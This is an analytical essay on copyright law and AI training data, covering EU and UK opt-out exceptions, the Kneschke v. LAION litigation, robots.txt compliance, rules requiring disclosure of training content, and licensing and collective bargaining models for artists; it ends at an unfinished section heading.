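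The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the same use of a resource whatever the law's starting rule. With AI training, bargaining costs too much relative to what each picture would earn. A $1 billion fund divided equally would pay 50 cents a picture, less than a clerk earns in five minutes, so nobody will bargain over a single picture, and the legal default will decide whether it is used.

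Judges have been wary of schemes that allow a work to be used unless its owner objects. In 2011 Judge Denny Chin, in New York, rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell digital copies of out-of-print books on those terms. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled against a French law that let a collecting society license out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months, because nothing in the law ensured that each author would hear about it. Both schemes involved supplying whole books to readers, which takes more from an author than analysis does, but the concern that some authors would never hear about the scheme applies equally to training.

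### The EU's two exceptions

The 2019 directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers universities, research institutes, libraries and museums that mine works for scientific research. Owners cannot opt out or forbid the copying by contract. Article 4 covers everyone else, for any purpose, so companies rely on it. It applies only if the company has lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved the right to mine it. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

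The Munich court ruled that Article 4 does not cover training because training does more than prepare an analysis, according to the headnotes on Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Bavarian legal database. The Hamburg appeal court left the question open in the LAION case, as Technology's Legal Edge notes. Advocate General Szpunar disagrees with the Munich court and reads Article 4 as covering training, though he warned that some of his views on training were provisional. He found his reading consistent with the "three-step test", which international treaties apply to copyright exceptions (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Under that test, an exception must concern certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

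The requirement about normal exploitation is the hardest to meet. If publishers come to sell training licences routinely, copying without one begins to look like a conflict with their business. The opt-out reduces this problem, since an owner who wants to sell licences can reserve the right first. The exception is therefore easier to defend where objecting is easy, but objecting is often difficult for freelancers.

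Critics also cite the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, under which the enjoyment and exercise of copyright "shall not be subject to any formality". They argue that having to post a machine-readable notice is such a formality. Defenders of Article 4 answer that a country may create an exception with no opt-out at all, so one that owners can opt out of leaves them better off. That answer holds only if an unconditional exception for commercial training would pass the three-step test. If it would fail, the opt-out is what keeps the exception lawful, so it matters a great deal whether owners can use it.

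Companies that breach the AI Act's duty to respect these reservations can be fined, though none of the money would go to the artist. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to follow robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists which automated visitors should stay out of which pages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

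### What counts as an objection

The German statute recognises an online objection only if it is "in machine-readable form". Nobody disputes that robots.txt meets this requirement, but the argument in the LAION case was over an objection in ordinary words. The stock-photo site that displayed Robert Kneschke's picture had prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to a translated court press release reproduced in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) from CEPIC, which represents picture agencies.

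At the first hearing, in 2024, LAION argued that an objection should follow a set format such as robots.txt. Kneschke answered that digital text is readable enough and that most authors lack the technical knowledge to use special formats, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Machine readable or not* (2024). The trial court ruled for LAION but indicated that the site's plain wording might count as a valid objection.

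The appeal court took a stricter view in December 2025. It held that software must be able to both detect and interpret an objection, as Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* explains. The court found that Kneschke had not shown that software could do this for an objection written in ordinary prose in the second half of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. However, it accepted that an agency's objection can protect the photographer whose work it sells, according to Grünecker.

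Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), published on Kluwer Copyright Blog, calls this the first substantive ruling on what makes an objection machine-readable. The ruling may already be out of date. The essay argues that it shows plain language did not count in 2021 but gives little guidance on 2025. In 2021, few programs could have worked out that a ban on "applets, bots or the like" rules out data mining. Language models can now do so easily, and it would be odd for a company that sells one to tell a judge that its software could not understand such a ban.

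If judges accept opt-outs written in plain language, artists can object in words they already use. Developers would have to run a model over each site's terms and tolerate its mistakes. That seems manageable for a large company, because one set of terms usually covers thousands of pages, but harder for a small laboratory.

The appeal court also found that LAION was a research organisation, so Kneschke would have lost however he had worded his opt-out. Owners can't opt out of copying for scientific research, as heise online's *AI Training* points out. The court did not think it mattered that commercial developers could use the dataset too. Letting a non-profit collect the data still gives companies only a limited way around objections, because a company that wants the pictures has to download them itself, and an effective objection applies to those copies.

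Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's final appeal on 3 September 2026. According to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, his lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data, because each check compared one picture with one caption. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge said that any open question about the directive must go to the EU Court of Justice. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected the judges to refer the case. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would probably delay the answer into 2028.

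### A reposted picture, a finished model and a freelancer without a website

Suppose the illustrator blocks every AI crawler from the portfolio site, but a fan copies the fox to a blog that blocks none. A crawler that visits the blog will find no objection to copying the drawing, because the illustrator's robots.txt file applies only to the portfolio site. British creative groups have asked for objections that apply to the work itself. The Alliance for IP, which represents rights owners, wants them to apply "irrespective of when, where and how" someone copies it. Developers prefer signals tied to a location because a crawler can check them when it arrives.

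A public register of objections, with a digital fingerprint of each picture, could close part of the gap. Developers would compare each download with the register before training. This would catch exact copies and many resized ones, but miss some that the fan had cropped or redrawn. The illustrator would still have to know about the register and submit forty drawings, though that is a smaller burden. The opt-in rule handles the repost better, because the lack of an objection on the blog would not count as permission.

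A model that has already learned from the drawing is harder to deal with under either rule. An objection made in 2026 doesn't change the weights of a model trained in 2024, and nobody has a dependable way to remove one picture's influence from them. It also doesn't remove older copies, so a developer may still find the fox in a Common Crawl snapshot from before the illustrator objected. Should that developer have to check again before training the next model?

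OpenAI told the British government that such a rule would create "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". This is a persuasive argument against requiring companies to retrain finished models, which can be very expensive, but a much weaker one against requiring them to check a register before starting a new training run. Comparing a dataset with a list is routine work for a company that already removes duplicates and poor-quality files, provided the objections come in a standard form rather than as individual letters.

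A freelancer who has no website and sells drawings to magazines, or posts them on a social network, cannot object through robots.txt, because only a site's owner can edit that file. The magazine may object, or may have sold a licence. The social network may have taken a licence through its terms of service and passed the posts on, as Reddit has done in deals with Google and OpenAI. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), by Enze Liu and colleagues, surveyed 203 professional artists. They badly wanted tools like robots.txt, but many did not know about them or had no control over the sites that displayed their work.

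The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for British creators, called individual opt-outs "significantly burdensome", and "impossible" for someone with many works. Collecting societies could object on behalf of all their members, which would help freelancers more than any file format for opting out. But nobody has settled what happens when co-authors disagree, for example if the writer of a picture book objects and the illustrator does not.

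### Whether crawlers comply

Robots.txt is a request, and nothing in it stops a crawler from fetching the page anyway.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains that feed common training datasets. Over one year, robots.txt restrictions grew to cover about 5 per cent of all the text in C4, a widely used collection, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources, which tend to be sites with staff. Most small sites had added no restrictions, perhaps because their owners did not mind or did not know.

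In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Taein Kim and colleagues varied the robots.txt instructions on their own institution's sites and tracked 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to follow stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers and so benefits from alarming figures, reported that about 13 per cent of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent two quarters earlier.

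These figures combine crawlers that collect training data with crawlers that fetch a page because a user has just asked a question about it. Several companies say the second kind of crawling is more like browsing. The big companies' training crawlers may well comply more often than the averages suggest, but an artist can't verify this, because a crawler that hides its identity leaves only an anonymous visit in the logs.

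Network companies can block AI crawlers, which works better than asking them to stay away. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began doing this by default for new customers in July 2025, in effect giving those sites an opt-in rule without legislation. Open Future worries in its essay that without agreed open standards, companies that stand between sites and crawlers could end up charging for access to the open web.

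Even when an opt-out works, its value depends on the owner's bargaining position. Schrepel (2026) makes this point in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objecting that Szpunar's opinion assumes press publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. A national newspaper might get a deal by blocking a crawler. An illustrator who blocks one keeps the drawings out of training, if the block works, but gets nothing else. That may be enough for an artist who cares more about consent than payment.

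### Four options and 11,520 replies

Britain already has a narrow mining exception, dating from 2014, for non-commercial research. Anyone else who copies works there for training needs a licence unless some other exception applies. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing this, and said that it preferred an exception with an opt-out, close to the EU's. The consultation ran until 25 February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them online and 1,410 by email. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results:

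| Option | Effect | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Existing law stays | 10% |
| Strengthen copyright | Developers need a licence in every case | 81% |
| Broad exception | Mining for any purpose, with few or no limits | "Very low" |
| Exception with opt-out (the government's choice) | Mining for any purpose unless the owner objects, plus transparency measures | 3% |

The earlier figure, 88 per cent in favour of licensing in every case, left out the emailed replies. Neither figure can be treated as a poll result. Many replies repeated template letters that campaigners had circulated, so the 81 per cent reflects both how well artists organised and what they thought.

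UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected to the opt-out plan, saying that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". One of the template letters argued that small creators were the least likely to opt out and the most vulnerable to competition from the resulting models. Several AI developers also disliked the plan, because they expected opting out to become so easy that the exception would cover little of value. They wanted the broad exception with no opt-out.

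Both predictions could come true at once. Film studios and newspapers would opt out because they have lawyers and web teams, and the exception would mainly supply developers with the work of people who have neither. Officials treated the two outcomes as alternatives and concluded that they couldn't tell how many works would remain available. A split seems more likely than either extreme, because the two groups of owners differ so much in resources.

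Japan and Singapore, which officials cited as models for a broad exception, are less permissive than that description suggests. Japan's exception has no formal opt-out, but under official guidance it does not cover works that the owner has restricted by technical means, including robots.txt. Singapore comes closer to a broad exception. It permits commercial training on lawfully accessed works, and even on infringing copies if the user did not know they were infringing.

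### What the Lords asked for and what the Act contains

While the consultation was open, a bill on data protection and digital records was going through Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, proposed amendments to it on AI and copyright. The first, which peers passed in January 2025, would have required the operators of AI crawlers to comply with British copyright law and identify themselves. The House of Commons removed them. On 12 May peers voted by 272 to 125 for a narrower amendment requiring ministers to make rules that would oblige AI companies to disclose the copyright works they use. By then Elton John and Paul McCartney had joined the public campaign.

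The Commons rejected that too, on the grounds that it would cost public money, which the elected house controls by convention. Peers sent back revised versions for about a month and then gave way. The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025.

Section 135 of the Act gave the government nine months to publish an economic impact assessment of its options. Section 136 required a report, by the same deadline, on developers' access to copyright works, transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement. Neither section changed what a developer may copy or what an artist may claim, and neither imposed the duty on AI companies that Kidron had asked for.

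### The plan dropped, with nothing in its place

The government published its report on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. It said that a broad exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward" and proposed no replacement. The government also said it would not strengthen copyright, change the law on models trained abroad, or intervene in the licensing market. It promised to gather evidence, work with industry on best practice for transparency, and keep technical standards under review. Its one firm proposal to change copyright law was to remove the protection that Britain has given since 1988 to works that a computer generates without a human author.

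The government said it was waiting partly because it had found no consensus on how to meet its aims. It had little evidence of how copyright affects AI development in Britain, and could not say whether an exception would attract investment, because companies deciding where to train also consider energy prices, the supply of computers and other countries' laws. It could not predict the effect on licensing, because most training will probably happen where the law is most permissive, and courts are still deciding how permissive those laws are. It also wanted to see the results of the American lawsuits, the EU's rules and the standards for crawlers.

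These are good reasons not to create an exception. If an opt-out law would not have moved training to Britain, artists would have given up a right for very little. But the same uncertainty is a poor reason to refuse the disclosure duty the Lords asked for, because that duty doesn't depend on where companies build their data centres. The government said it would first watch how disclosure rules work elsewhere. Waiting mainly hurts artists, because developers continue to train while ministers collect evidence.

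Artists' protest contributed to the reversal. Officials cited the strength of opposition, and a plan with 81 per cent support would probably not have been dropped. Developers who thought the plan too weak also opposed it, and the government failed to find evidence for it. Opponents only had to agree that the plan was bad to stop it, but replacing it would have required a Commons majority for a particular rule, which neither the campaigners nor Kidron's allies in the Lords had.

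The campaigners also won less than it seems. The large AI companies told the consultation that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies, argued that models "will still be trained on UK data" whether or not British owners opt out. The argument is self-interested but largely correct, as the example of the illustrator in Leeds suggests. Defeating the exception did preserve a claim against anyone who trains in Britain, and it kept the government from endorsing the idea that silence means permission, which matters if other countries are watching.

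Since March the government has moved slowly. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose the works used to train AI. It passed 10,000 signatures, far short of the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate. On 27 August 2026 the government replied that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review of how creators can control their work online.

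On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. She first asked which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. She noted that the government had still not said what regulatory action it intended to take, and asked when it would publish the review and when it would open the consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces that it had planned for the summer. She also asked whether an interim report on labelling AI-generated content would still appear in the autumn. She wanted answers by 30 October, but the government does not seem to have published any by early December.

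## Duties to disclose training material

Baroness Kidron wanted AI companies to disclose which works they use because owners can't enforce their rights without first showing that somebody copied their work. A trader who prints the fox in the raincoat on T-shirts has to put them on sale, where the illustrator may see them, but a developer makes its copies on private servers and sells a product that rarely shows any of them. Szpunar pointed out that Like Company ran into this problem in its case against Google.

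### How owners find out now

The easiest evidence to get is a public dataset. In 2023 *The Atlantic* published a search tool for Books3 that let authors look up their books by name. LAION's list of picture links allowed similar searches, and Sarah Andersen's lawsuit began with one. But a developer that builds its own collection and publishes nothing gives owners no list to search, so owners most easily discover use of their work by the most open developers.

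A model's outputs can also show that a developer trained on a work, as they did in GEMA's case, but a model is much less likely to reproduce a drawing from one portfolio page than a famous song. If it doesn't reproduce the drawing, that doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

American courts can also order a company to hand over internal records, which is how authors learned where Anthropic got its books. The claimant must first survive a motion to dismiss, then pay to search the records, which came to 100 terabytes in Stability's case. That search can cost more than the claim is worth. The *New York Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024. In the EU, a court can order the other side to produce evidence only after the claimant has presented reasonably available evidence of its own.

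These methods suit a newspaper or a record label. Suppose an illustrator has 200 pictures online, 60 on a portfolio site and 140 on a social network and magazine websites. The illustrator suspects that a company trained an image generator on some of them, but has never seen it produce a near-copy and can't pay lawyers to investigate a suspicion. Legislators have adopted or proposed four rules that might help:

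| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who gets the information | How exact it is | If the developer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act summary | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Everyone | Large public datasets and the main websites scraped | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's AB 2013 | In force, with an appeal pending | Everyone | A "high-level summary" on 12 topics | No penalty of its own, but the state can sue under another law |
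| TRAIN Act | Bill in the U.S. Congress | The owner who asks | That owner's own works | Court presumes that the developer copied them |
| French presumption of use | Bill passed by the Senate | The court | The works in the lawsuit | Developer loses the point unless it disproves use |

### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty also covers models whose weights are free to download. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for older models.

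The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that they must fill in. How much a company has to reveal depends on where it got the material:

- It must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of its public data of that type, such as text or images.
- For pages it scraped itself, it must name its crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10 per cent of website domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
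- For licensed works, it need only say that it has licences and whether they cover text, images or something else.
- It must name other private collections only if the public already knows about them.

A company must also describe what it did to respect owners' opt-outs. The Commission did not require a list of individual works, because the Act calls for a "summary". It recommends, but does not require, that companies tell owners on request whether they scraped a particular website. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the duty, can order corrections and impose fines, but does not check whether a company used a specific work.

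A summary helps the illustrator most when it names a dataset that anyone can search. Suppose it names LAION-5B, and five of the 200 pictures are in it. A developer that picked two billion of the dataset's 5.85 billion pictures at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of taking at least one of the five. The figure is rough because developers filter their data, but Judge Orrick let Andersen's claim go ahead based on a similar search.

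A list of domains is much less useful. The social network will almost certainly be on it, but that shows only that the company took some pictures from a site that holds many. The portfolio site, with its 60 pictures, could easily fall outside the top 10 per cent. The illustrator can ask the company about that site, but the company can ignore the request.

### What companies have published so far

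The first summaries came mostly from small developers. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026, before the AI Office could fine anyone. They found four, plus a Microsoft document that looked like an attempt at one, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google had put very brief descriptions of their data in the documents that accompany new models.

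Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when it gained that power. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the paper's three co-authors work, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that it thinks should have one but don't. It grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness, meaning how well people can find, understand and act on it. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Midjourney's image and video models a D and a D+.

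The lab's grades are somewhat harsh because its method treats the form's optional fields as compulsory, so a company that did exactly what the Commission requires could not get full marks. The specific omissions it found are harder to excuse. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab's review of 7 August, reports that no company had listed the websites it crawled, though the form expressly requires the main ones. Most companies named Common Crawl but did not say which of its regular snapshots they used, so an owner can't look up whether a page was included. Some did not name their crawlers, and an owner needs those names to block them.

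The lab reports that the AI Office is now investigating the summaries. In *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) expected the Office to deal with safety and security first. If it does, illustrators may wait some time for the missing domain lists.

### California's high-level summary

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It applies to more developers than the EU rule but requires less of them. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the law's 12 disclosure topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted material. The law has no minimum company size. It also seems to cover companies that substantially modify someone else's model, as Goodwin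 (2026) warned its clients.

OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into public material, material from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. The illustrator could have guessed most of this. Collection dates help a little, since a company that stopped collecting in 2023 can't have used a drawing first posted in 2024. Otherwise, the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic stop well short of describing particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

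The law's purpose partly explains this. California defends the law as a way to give consumers information they want about a system's biases and gaps. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces such rules partly to academics who campaigned for something like nutrition labels for AI. A label of that kind can help consumers judge a product, but an artist who suspects that her work was used without permission learns nothing from it.

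AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. California would probably sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue under that law only after losing money or property because of the breach, and an illustrator would struggle to show that a vague summary caused that loss.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block AB 2013 just before it took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague to follow, and destroys trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block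 California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a possibility was not enough. The federal appeals court for the western states heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. Popular AI found no decision by 28 November.

The vagueness argument has some merit, since a developer can't easily tell how much detail a "high-level summary" on 12 open-ended topics needs. But fixing this by requiring exact lists would strengthen xAI's complaint about trade secrets. California's law may well survive in court largely because it requires developers to disclose so little.

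### A subpoena for one owner's works

The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act would require disclosure to individual copyright owners rather than to the public. Senator Peter Welch introduced it in 2024 and again in July 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. Congress has not passed it, and it lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, though Welch could reintroduce it.

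The procedure resembles one that Congress created in 1998 for identifying people who infringe copyright online:

1. The owner swears to a good-faith belief that a developer trained on the owner's work, and promises to use the answer only to protect the copyright.
2. A court clerk issues a subpoena, an order to produce records. The owner doesn't have to file a lawsuit or persuade a judge first.
3. The developer hands over copies of the owner's works from its training data, or records that identify them with certainty.
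4. The owner keeps the material confidential.
5. If the developer does not comply, a court will presume that it copied the works unless it proves otherwise.

This is the only one of the four rules that could let the illustrator find out which of the 200 pictures a company used. A developer that ignored the subpoena would by default be treated as having used them, though that might not hurt it much, because it could still plead fair use. The illustrator would still need to have registered the pictures and to send each developer a separate subpoena.

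Developers have reason to worry about the number of subpoenas. In 2003 the American record industry used the 1998 procedure to seek the names of a few thousand suspected file sharers, until an appeals court ruled that it did not apply to companies that merely carried the traffic. A collecting society could file AI subpoenas on a similar scale. The TRAIN Act would let courts punish requests made in bad faith, but this would not deter large numbers of illustrators from making requests in good faith.

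### Presuming use unless the developer disproves it

A French bill would shift the burden of proof to AI developers without requiring them to disclose their records. Senator Laure Darcos and colleagues filed it in December 2025, and the Senate passed it in April 2026, but it needs the National Assembly's approval to become law. A court would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The developer could then rebut the presumption by showing that it had not used the work.

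The presumption helps only owners who have at least a little evidence. For the 60 portfolio pictures, the illustrator could produce server logs showing visits from the company's crawler. The social network holds the logs for the pictures posted there, so the illustrator would need other evidence, such as a search result from a public dataset or an output close to one of the drawings.

Establishing that a company used the pictures may also matter less than it appears to. France has adopted the EU's text and data mining exception, so if that exception covers training, the company has broken no rule unless the owner validly opted out. The presumption is most useful to owners who did opt out and suspect that a crawler copied their work anyway.

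The main objection is that a developer may have to prove that it did not use a work. A company that never used the pictures but kept poor records would lose even if the illustrator had only a plausible suspicion. The reply is that the company can keep better records and the illustrator can't, and courts often put the burden on the side that holds the evidence. This is persuasive for future models, but the burden is rather unfair for models that companies trained before anyone told them to keep such records, and a legislature could exempt those.

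In *The Battle for Data*, a study that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) treats a presumption that a work was used in training as a barrier comparable to licensing every item. Biga points out that creators could still sue over what a model generates. That would do little for the illustrator, whose pictures the generator has never reproduced.

The idea could spread beyond France. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to urge new rules on AI and copyright (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026), but only the Commission can propose EU legislation. In September the Commission opened a consultation that included the use of copyright works in AI, with a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

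### Secrets, billions of files and small developers

xAI says that its choice of datasets is "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, accepts that xAI probably has real secrets but doubts that a high-level summary would expose them. A company can admit that it filters its data without explaining the filter. Hattingh also allows that disclosure to a regulator might meet some of the public's interest in the data.

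The objection is weak against the TRAIN Act's private answers but much stronger against a complete public list, which would save a competitor years of work. A rival learns nothing useful from the fact that a model trained on one picture of a fox. But owners could pool their answers to reconstruct a developer's sources, which is a good reason for the confidentiality rule.

Developers also say that they can't account for billions of items, but even a non-profit like LAION published a list that long. If each link takes about 100 bytes, the links for two billion pictures come to 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Software can search such a list quickly. The search would miss copies that other people had cropped or reposted unless the developer also stored a fingerprint of each picture, and it can't help where a developer has thrown its records away.

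A disclosure duty, unlike an opt-in rule, does not require a developer to know who owns each picture, because the owners can look for their own work.

The early EU summaries give little support to the reasonable concern that disclosure would cost small companies too much. The best grades went to developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, while the richest laboratories got Cs and Ds. Some of the others with high grades, such as Bria AI, train only on licensed works, for which the form requires little detail. Subpoenas would be harder on small companies, since a firm of three people can't answer thousands of them by hand. Legislators could let developers offer a public search tool instead. A company that only adapts another firm's model knows nothing about the original training data, so the EU's form sensibly requires it to report only the data it added.

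Developers also have reason to resist disclosure because owners who find out may sue. If the illustrator had registered all 200 pictures separately and in time, and a court rejected fair use, statutory damages would be between $150,000 and $30 million. Thousands of such awards could ruin a company. But Congress could change the rules on statutory damages and still let owners find out who copied their work.

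## Ways of paying for training

If developers had to disclose their training data, the illustrator might learn which drawings a company used, but somebody would still have to decide whether the company owes money for them, how much, and to whom. Developers and owners can agree on this by contract, or a legislature can decide.

### Four mechanisms

| Mechanism | Who can refuse | Who sets the price | Who receives the money |
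|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The owner or the developer | The two of them | The owner, who pays the creator whatever their contract requires |
| Voluntary collective licence | Any owner, by not joining, and the developer | The collecting society and the developer, sometimes with a court as referee | The society's members |
| Compulsory licence | No owner | A statute, tribunal or official committee | Owners, including those who objected |
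| Levy with a right to payment that creators can't sign away | No creator | The legislature, or a tariff negotiated under its rules | Creators in person, usually through a society |

The first two let owners refuse, so they suit artists who care most about consent. Owners cannot refuse a compulsory licence, as Copyright Agency, the Australian collecting society for writers and visual artists, defines the term in its *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025).

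American songwriters have been subject to a compulsory licence since 1909. Once a song has been released, anyone may record their own version for a fee set by law. Congress fixed that fee at two cents a copy and left it there until 1978, while consumer prices rose more than sixfold. A panel of judges now sets the rate. If a statute fixed the fee for AI training, inflation could erode its value in the same way.

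The fourth mechanism, a right to payment that creators cannot waive, matters most to people who have already signed their other rights away. Germany has charged makers of recording equipment a levy since 1965, because people copy music at home and nobody can license each copy. European law on film and record rentals goes further by giving authors and performers who transfer their rental rights to a producer a claim to fair payment that they cannot waive. Under a similar rule for training, an illustrator who drew a picture book for a flat fee and owns none of it would still be paid. The usual objection is that publishers would anticipate the payment and offer a smaller initial fee, which seems likely where illustrators have little bargaining power.

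The extended collective licence, which Nordic countries have used since the 1960s, falls between the voluntary and compulsory kinds. A society that represents many owners in a field signs a licence, and the law extends it to owners who never joined, usually with a right to opt out. As with the French scheme for out-of-print books, the worry is that some authors will never hear about it.

### What companies have paid so far

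Most deals with reported values are individual licences with large rights holders, and many of those values come from press reports or company accounts rather than the contracts.

| Field | Deal | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| News | News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| News | *The New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
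| Academic books and journals | Informa, owner of Taylor & Francis, and Microsoft, 2024 | $10 million to begin with |
| Trade books | HarperCollins and an AI company, 2024 | $5,000 a title for three years |
| Images | Shutterstock and several AI companies, 2023 | $104 million in a year |

Music companies have signed many licensing deals with AI companies, but almost none of the prices are public. IT Brief Australia lists agreements between AI platforms and Universal, Warner and Sony, and one between the music generator Udio and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. Outside music, it lists Google's deal with the news agency AAP and the design company Canva's deal with Getty Images. Jonathan Dworkin of Universal told the same outlet that the music business beat piracy because streaming services built a better product, and he hopes the same will happen with AI. The comparison is only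 partly encouraging, because streaming services had to pay. Sending a song to a listener without permission was plainly illegal, and American courts have not said that about training.

Much less reaches individuals. HarperCollins split its fee equally, so an author who agreed got $2,500. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith turned down the offer for a children's picture book, which at least shows that authors could refuse. Taylor & Francis authors complained in 2024 that nobody had asked them. Shutterstock pays its contributors from a fund, in proportion to how much of their work is in the datasets it sells. If it had passed on the entire $104 million, contributors would have received an average of less than 15 cents for each of the more than 700 million images in its library. Staff journalists usually have no claim to such income, though the French newspaper *Le Monde* agreed to give its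 journalists a quarter of it.

A market for training licences exists, but it works for owners with large catalogues and someone to negotiate for them, and it leaves out illustrators with small portfolios.

Collecting societies are the obvious remedy, and they have started small. Stim, the Swedish songwriters' society, launched a licence for AI music companies in September 2025. In Australia, Copyright Agency extended its business licence in May 2025 so that office staff could put news articles into AI prompts. That is a much smaller use than training a commercial model on a million books, and the society needs its members' authority before it can license training. In March 2026 it began asking them whether and how to license their work for that purpose (Copyright Agency, 2026).

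### The law against bargaining together

In the United States, illustrators who try to do the same thing could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on prices, and freelancers count as competitors because each one is a separate business. If a thousand illustrators agreed not to license their drawings for less than $5 each, the agreement could be illegal price-fixing, even if each had far less bargaining power than the buyer. Employees, unlike most book illustrators, may bargain through a union, which is why Hollywood's screenwriters could strike in 2023 and win contract terms on AI.

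The music societies ASCAP and BMI found a way around this, but the government sued them, and they have operated under court orders since 1941. ASCAP cannot demand exclusive rights from its members, must license anyone who asks, and has to accept a fee set by a federal judge if the two sides can't agree. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the societies' blanket licences were not automatically illegal, because a licence for millions of songs was a product that no single songwriter could sell. A society licensing pictures for training could make the same argument, but it would have to do so as a defendant in an antitrust suit and would risk triple damages if it lost.

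Congress already lets copyright owners negotiate jointly, without antitrust liability, over several of the Copyright Act's compulsory licences, including the one for internet radio. The 2023 version of Representative Deborah Ross's Protect Working Musicians Act would have let independent musicians bargain together with streaming services and AI developers, but it did not become law. According to Giella, the White House suggested in its March 2026 framework that Congress consider a voluntary licensing or collective rights system in which owners could negotiate payment "without incurring antitrust liability".

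An exemption of that kind would take little to enact and would help, but perhaps not by much. Owners could make a joint offer, but no developer would have to accept it, and a company that expects to win on fair use has no reason to buy a license. Owners would have much more power if they could also withhold their work together. Developers can reply, with some justification, that joint refusal by the largest publishers and record labels would amount to a cartel, and that Google could afford its prices more easily than a university spin-off could. Limiting the exemption to individuals and small firms, the owners who need it, would meet most of that objection.

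### India's single licence

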